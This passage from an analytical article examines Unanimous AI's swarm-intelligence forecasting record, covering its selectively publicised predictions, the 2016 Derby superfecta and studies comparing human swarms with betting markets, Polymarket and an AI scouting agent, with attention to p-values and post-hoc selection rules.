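Later Oscar forecasts are harder to check. On March 13, 2023, the day after the ceremony, Unanimous AI advertised an accuracy of 87.5%. The Academy gave out 23 awards that year, and no whole number of correct picks out of 23 comes to 87.5%, so the company must have scored only some of the awards, as it did in 2016. Getting 7 of 8 or 14 of 16 right, for example, would give 87.5%.

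On March 13, 2026, two days before that year's ceremony, Unanimous AI published a forecast by 35 film fans using its newer chat-based method. The company called the picks "more surprising than most", which makes them a better test than a list of favourites. It had announced its 2023 score within a day, but its next blog post after the 2026 forecast came on May 20 and was about a forecasting study.

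### Remembering the hits

The table lists publicised forecasts of a single winner where both the pick and the result are clear. The baseline is a simple alternative pick, usually the betting favourite or the team with the best record.

| Published | Event | Swarm's pick | Winner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Stanley Cup | Penguins | Penguins | Sharks (members' vote) |
| Before the 2016 Finals | NBA Finals | Warriors | Cavaliers | Warriors (favourite) |
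| August 2016 | World Series | Cubs | Cubs | Cubs (best record) |
| November 2016 | US president | Clinton | Trump | Clinton (FiveThirtyEight) |
| Spring 2017 | World Series | Cubs | Astros | Cubs (favourite) |
| May 2017 | Kentucky Derby | Classic Empire | Always Dreaming | Always Dreaming (favourite) |
| August 2017 | World Series | Dodgers | Astros | Dodgers (best record) |
| October 2017 | World Series | Indians | Astros | Dodgers (best record) |
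| July 2020 | World Series | Dodgers | Dodgers | Dodgers (favourite) |
| October 2024 | World Series | Dodgers | Dodgers | Dodgers (best record) |
| February 2025 | Super Bowl | Eagles | Eagles | Chiefs (narrow favourite) |

The swarm was right five times out of 11. Its pick matched the baseline in seven rows. In the other four, the swarm was right about the hockey and the Super Bowl, the favourite won the Derby, and both were wrong about the 2017 World Series in October. This is a respectable record for groups of fans, but it falls far short of the unbroken streak in the company's 2016 review.

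Even this list contains only forecasts that somebody publicised, so it is not a fair sample. In 2026, Unanimous AI's blog had 581 posts, 279 of them filed under sports predictions and 63 under politics. In November 2016, the company's *UNU Makes Yet Another Remarkable Prediction in Chicago* (2016) reported that people on UNU had answered more than 250,000 questions that year. Most were probably not forecasts that anyone could check, but the company had many answers to choose from. There seems to be no complete public tally of its forecasts and their results.

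A few striking successes are weak evidence of accuracy without a tally. Suppose each of the 279 sports posts contained one forecast with a 5% chance of coming true. About 14 would come true by luck, enough for a press release every few months over several years. This can mislead readers even if nobody lies. Journalists write about surprising successes, the company links to the articles, and encyclopedia entries then cite them, while the misses remain in old blog posts.

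Selection among the 279 forecasts is a weaker explanation for the 2016 Derby itself. If all of them had been as difficult as that superfecta, at about 1 in 1,600, the chance of at least one success would have been only 16%. Nearly all were far easier, so the chance of a success that unlikely was even lower. But selection among bettors may still matter, because many other people also held winning tickets that day and none of them had a press release.

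In *Swarm Intelligence predicts Stanley Cup with precision*, Unanimous AI answers sceptics by saying that outsiders published its picks in advance. That does not solve the selection problem, because a company can publish every forecast in advance and still choose which ones to talk about later. All three of the 2017 World Series forecasts, for example, came out before the result.

A better reply is that Rosenberg never promised perfection. He told Finley that in a week when a swarm does badly, its members will have done worse individually. The 2017 Derby and the Stanley Cup fit that claim. But the company didn't report how a vote of its 23 experts would have done in the Derby, which would have been a harder test for the swarm than the experts' average.

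### The Derby pick in later years

The company has continued to promote itself with the 2016 superfecta, though some details have changed. The year-end review gave the winnings on a $20 bet as $11,800, up from the earlier figure of $10,842. In posts about the 2025 Super Bowl, the company wrote that its tradition of predicting big events "started back in 2016" with a challenge from a CBS reporter, but it had been publishing forecasts since 2015. The reporter wrote for TechRepublic, which CBS owned at the time.

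Journalists and readers also recall the pick around the time of each Derby. Slashdot's *How Badly Did ChatGPT and Copilot Fail to Predict the Winners* (2025), published that May, opened with the swarm that had "stunned horse-racing fans" in 2016, then added that its picks a year later weren't even close. It said that asking an AI to pick the Derby had since become almost a tradition. In 2025, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both chose the favourite, Journalism, who finished second to Sovereignty.

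## Tests against bookmakers and prediction markets, 2017 to 2026

Besides its one-off forecasts, Unanimous AI has run longer studies in which swarms forecast every game on a list and researchers score all the forecasts by the same rule. These studies are better evidence than a single superfecta because researchers can't leave out the misses and can more easily calculate how well luck alone would have done. The papers report this comparison as a p-value, the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the method had no advantage. By convention, researchers call a p-value below 0.05 significant.

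### What a swarm has to beat

In its studies, the company makes three different claims: that a swarm is more accurate than its average member, than a plain vote of the same people, and than the betting market.

Almost any way of combining a group's opinions will beat its average member, so a swarm that does this may be doing no better than a vote would. If 25 people each have a 55% chance of picking the right team, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right about 69% of the time. Real fans would gain less from voting because they read the same news and make many of the same mistakes.

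Beating the market is much harder. The odds already reflect what many well-informed bettors think, and the bookmaker takes a cut. At the standard odds of $110 to win $100, the average profit per dollar bet is

profit = w × (100 / 110) − (1 − w) ≈ 1.909w − 1,

where w is the share of bets won. The profit is zero at the break-even rate of 52.4%. Someone who wins half the time loses 4.5 cents per dollar, and someone who wins 55% makes 5 cents. These figures apply to bets against the spread. If people simply pick the winner, they can be right 60% of the time and still lose money, because bets on favourites pay less.

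Small advantages also take many bets to prove. A bettor with a true win rate of 55% would need about 2,200 bets for an 80% chance of a record significantly better than break-even. A bettor with a true win rate of 60% would need about 260.

### Premier League football

In the first of the longer studies, Rosenberg and Pescetelli used UNU to forecast all 50 English Premier League matches played over five weeks in 2016. They paid 25 to 31 fans $2.50 a week to predict ten matches as a win for either team or a draw, first alone in a survey and then as a swarm. The swarm got 72% right, compared with 55% for its average member and 64% for SAM, a statistical model from the University of Salford whose predictions the BBC published. The swarm's score was good given that 94% of the participants were Americans following a foreign league.

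The study supports the claim that a swarm beats its average member, though less firmly than the reported p-value of 0.03 suggests. That figure counts only differences in the swarm's favour, and counting differences in both directions would roughly double it. The swarm's lead over SAM was only four matches, which could easily be luck. The researchers could have counted a majority vote from everyone's survey answers, but the paper does not report one. It does not compare the swarm with betting odds either, so it gives no evidence about profit.

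Digital Trends credited the study to "researchers at Oxford University". Pescetelli was at Oxford, but the first author was Rosenberg.

### Hockey and the Las Vegas odds

*Artificial Swarm Intelligence vs Vegas Betting Markets* (Rosenberg and Willcox, 2018) compared swarms with bookmakers' odds for the 2017–18 National Hockey League season. Both authors worked for Unanimous AI. Each week for 20 weeks, 25 to 36 fans predicted ten games and then chose a "pick of the week", the team they thought most likely to win.

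Over all 200 games, the swarm was right 61% of the time, compared with the 55% that the odds implied. The difference is promising but just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0665). The paper's abstract gives win rates of 85% for the swarm and 62% for Vegas favourites "across the 200 games", but both figures come from the 20 picks of the week.

The swarm made those picks before the games, so it was not choosing its successes afterwards. Knowing which games are predictable is also a useful skill for a bettor. But 85% of 20 is only 17 correct picks. The paper gives the probability of doing so well by chance as 0.0057. If each pick had a 62% chance of winning, the chance of getting 17 or more right would be about 0.024, and the chance of getting 18 or more would be about 0.006. The paper's calculation may therefore have left out the swarm's actual score of 17 by mistake.

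The paper also reports a 170% return on investment from the picks of the week. This is the growth of an imaginary $100 bankroll, with 15% of it bet each week and the winnings reinvested. The profit was about a third of the total amount bet, which is still very high. Spreading each week's stake over all ten picks would have turned $100 into about $122, a profit of roughly 7 cents per dollar bet. A bettor who only breaks even in the long run would do that well over 200 bets roughly 15% of the time.

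As in the football study, participants filled in individual surveys, but the paper does not report their average score or their majority vote, so it tests only the claim about the market.

The company found that selecting games had a similar effect in basketball. According to Unanimous AI's *Season-Long NBA Study Shows Swarm AI Beats Vegas, Produces 57% ROI*, a swarm picked 72% of winners over a season, and its return more than doubled when the company kept only the games that scored well on a "Conviction Index".

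### Four seasons of Sportspicker

The company has sold its swarms' picks since 2019 through Sportspicker AI, a subscription service. Its largest study, *"Human Swarms" of Novice Sports Fans Beat Professional Handicappers* (Schumann, Rosenberg and Willcox, 2023), is based on the service's record in the National Football League (NFL). Swarms of about 24 fans forecast 1,027 games against the spread over four seasons. The researchers, all from the company, selected 368 bets and won 62.5% of them. The paper compares this with the 55% that good professional bettors achieve (p = 0.002). It reports a profit of about 21 cents per dollar bet, slightly more than the 19 cents that a 62.5% win rate would earn at standard odds.

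If the company had fixed its selection rules before the first season, this would be strong evidence that it could beat the market, because luck would hardly ever produce such a record over 368 bets. But the rules use more than the swarm's confidence, and some call for betting against the swarm. One is to bet against whichever pick the swarm supports most strongly, on the theory that the public is overconfident about that team. Another is to bet on an underdog that the swarm has picked, but only if the swarm's support is below 67.5%. The paper does not give the swarm's accuracy on all 1,027 games, so the result is evidence for the rules and the swarm together.

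Betting against the fans may be sensible, because naive gamblers too often expect favourites to beat the spread, according to work described by Data Colada, a blog about behavioural research. But an ordinary survey might reveal the same bias, and the paper does not compare the swarm with one.

The paper also does not say when the company chose its rules. The paper's figures for 2019 do not match the picks that Sportspicker sold. It counts 84 bets that season, 63.1% of which won. Sportspicker had already announced a record of 55 wins and 42 losses by week 10, according to Unanimous AI's *Sports Predictions*. Unanimous AI's full-season review, *Sportspicker AI*, gives a final record of 102 wins, 83 losses and 4 ties, or 55.1%.

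Most likely, the company worked out the rules later and applied them to its old forecasts. Unanimous AI's *Sportspicker AI Defies Odds, Posts Even Better Record* describes how the company used the 2020 break in professional sport to compare a year of predictions with the odds and results. Its data scientists found "several patterns" and built a new model for choosing picks. Rules fitted to past games will look good on those games whether or not they work in future, so the 2019 season should not count as a test of them.

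The picks sent to subscribers are fairer evidence. A bettor who only breaks even in the long run would match the 2019 record about 25% of the time. The company acknowledged that subscribers who followed the service's advice on how much to bet per game roughly broke even that season. It also warned readers that 70% accuracy over the long term was "a fantasy".

The 2022 picks did better. Unanimous AI's *New Study Details Sportspicker AI Remarkable 4-Year Run of NFL Forecasting* gives their record as 65–43–4, or 60.2%, almost the same as the paper's 60.4% for that season. A coin-flipper would do at least as well about 2% of the time, and a break-even bettor about 6%. In December the company had advertised a 60–33 record in *Sportspicker AI beats the experts in December*, so it won only 5 of the last 15 bets, not counting ties.

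People sometimes have seasons this good without a swarm. Five NFL.com editors, including Bhanpuri and Blair, picked games against the spread in 2023. The best won 60.0% of 265 decided picks, and the worst won 49.8%. Their consensus picks, apparently the games on which all five agreed, went 35–20–1, or 63.6%. That sample is too small to show that a simple vote works as well as Sportspicker's rules, but the paper needed this kind of comparison.

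### Conversational swarms

In 2023, the company introduced a method that replaces the puck with conversation. Software divides a large group into subgroups of about four to seven people, who discuss the question by text chat. Each subgroup has an AI agent, built on a large language model, which picks out the main arguments and sends them to the agents in other subgroups to present in their own chats. The software favours arguments that a subgroup has not heard and that challenge its current view. A language model estimates which answer each person supports and how strongly, and the software combines these estimates into the group's answer.

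*Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with voting on an IQ test. People working alone averaged 45.7% correct. Simulated votes among random sets of these people scored 64.1%, and conversational swarms of about 35 people scored 80.5%. Slightly more than half of the improvement over individuals therefore came from voting, but the swarms' further gain was significant (p = 0.008). This time the company calculated the group's IQ on the standard scale and got 128, compared with 452 for the Derby swarm.

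The simulated voters were different people from the swarms' members, and the vote had two stages, which may have made it weaker than a direct count. IQ puzzles also suit discussion particularly well because someone who spots the pattern can show it to everyone else, which isn't possible with the winner of a future game.

Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task*, had groups of 20 to 25 fans predict the winners of 59 baseball games. They emphasise 27 "High Confidence" picks, in which the group expected its team to win by at least 1.5 runs. Of these, 78% were correct, while the odds implied 57% (p = 0.020). Of the other 32 picks, only 41% were correct, against an implied 53%. Overall, 34 of the 59 picks were correct, about two more than the odds implied.

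The paper suggests betting against the low-confidence picks. The difference between the two sets may be real, but a method no better than the odds overall will often look good on one part of the games and bad on the rest. Applying the same cutoff to new games would test whether the difference is real.

### The Polymarket study

In the company's next study, *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026), conversational swarms of 25 to 30 fans forecast 56 professional basketball games against the spread over 12 weeks. Each group had about five minutes per game. The researchers used a different cutoff this time, excluding six games on which opinion was almost evenly split, and the swarms got 31 of the other 50 right, or 62%. Three of the paper's four authors work for Unanimous AI, and the fourth, Ganesh Mani, is at Carnegie Mellon University.

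Unanimous AI's press release *Teams Connected by Thinkscape® software shown to Outperform Prediction Markets* (2026) announced that the swarms had beaten Polymarket, a large prediction market, by 62% to 55%, but gave no significance test for this comparison. The paper reports a test with a p-value of 0.062, but that test excludes the 12 games with the least conversation. The swarms got only 5 of those right, and excluding them raises the swarms' accuracy to 68.4%.

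The table gives the chance that a forecaster with a given true accuracy would do at least as well as the swarms.

| Games counted | Swarms' record | 50% (coin-flipper) | 52.4% (break-even) | 54.8% (Polymarket's score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 31–19 | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| 38 with more conversation | 26–12 | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Across all 50 games, the lead over Polymarket could easily be due to chance. A lively discussion may well be a sign of a better forecast, but the paper does not say that the researchers chose the cutoff in advance, and the 2025 baseball study had divided its games at the average rate of conversation, not at the bottom quarter.

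The measure of Polymarket's accuracy is also odd. Rosenberg and colleagues counted which team had attracted more contracts instead of using the market's prices. When each side costs about 50 cents, the market is forecasting a toss-up, whichever side people trade more. The score of 54.8% isn't possible with either 50 or 38 games, so the researchers must have counted some games differently. They estimated the number of people in each market, 4,000 to 5,000, by dividing the money traded by the average size of a contract, which counts someone who trades ten times as ten people.

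A better test in the same paper is whether the swarms' picks would have made money on Polymarket. Buying 100 shares of each pick at roughly 50 cents a share would have made a profit of $634 on all 50 games. That beat 96% of simulated bettors who chose sides at random (p = 0.039). At standard bookmaker odds, the return would have been 18.4%, though a bettor who breaks even on average would get 31 or more of the 50 right about one time in nine.

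The participants also made personal predictions before each discussion. The 43 people who forecast at least 12 games averaged 52%, and the swarms' advantage over individuals was not quite significant (p = 0.071). The paper does not compare the swarms with the majority vote of these predictions, although the researchers had the data and the comparison would have been useful. The company made such a comparison in its 2024 fantasy football study, which the paper cites. In that study, conversational swarms chose better players than the most popular choices in a survey (p < 0.001).

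### An agent that looks things up

In November 2026, the company published a baseball study that tested a different use of AI, *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*. Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) divided fans into separate groups of four or five to forecast 34 games. Half the groups had an AI agent called Scout, which followed the conversation, searched the internet for missing facts and added them to the chat. Groups took turns with and without Scout, so its effect did not depend on which groups knew more about baseball. Three of the four authors work for the company, and the fourth was again Mani.

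Groups with Scout picked the winner 42 times out of 55 (76.4%), compared with 33 out of 55 (60.0%) for groups without it (p = 0.050). The p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement, and a two-sided test would give about 0.10. The main analysis provides stronger evidence because it also measured how far each group's forecast was from the actual margin of victory and adjusted for the difficulty of each game. Scout reduced this error by 25% (p = 0.006).

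Scout did not help groups predict whether total runs would be above or below the bookmakers' figure. Accuracy was 41.2% with Scout and 44.9% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the researchers analysed both kinds of question in one model, the effect on picking winners had a p-value of 0.073. They suggest that Scout helps only when people already know something about the task, which is plausible but needs another study.

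The experiment mainly compares groups with and without the agent. It doesn't test whether swarming works, because the groups forecast separately. The paper also compares the Scout groups' accuracy with the 56.2% that the betting odds implied for their picks (p = 0.002). But several groups forecast each game, so one surprising result could make several of them right or wrong together. If the games were split evenly between the two kinds of question, the groups were asked to pick a winner in only 17 of them. In the extreme case where all the Scout groups agreed on every game, their record would amount to about 13 out of 17, and the p-value would be around 0.07. Scout could also search the whole internet and might have found the odds.

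### Outside tests and AI forecasters

No independent team appears to have replicated the company's forecasting results. Researchers at Oxford, Carnegie Mellon and other universities have co-authored its studies with company staff. Brenne and Meske (2026), of Ruhr University Bochum, are outside the company, but in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* they tested groups of language models instead of people. They found that combining answers from one or several models reduced errors on eight estimation problems. The models answered separately, so their method was closer to Galton's crowd than to a swarm.

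Such a replication would be cheap. Each participant in the basketball study received about $6.50 for four games, which comes to less than $50 per game for a whole group. An outside team could publish its rules and picks in advance, score every game, and report the members' majority vote and the market price alongside the swarm's forecast.

A test of a swarm should also have an AI forecast the same games alone. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind. A swarm that beats a group of fans may therefore still forecast worse than an AI that costs far less and needs no group.
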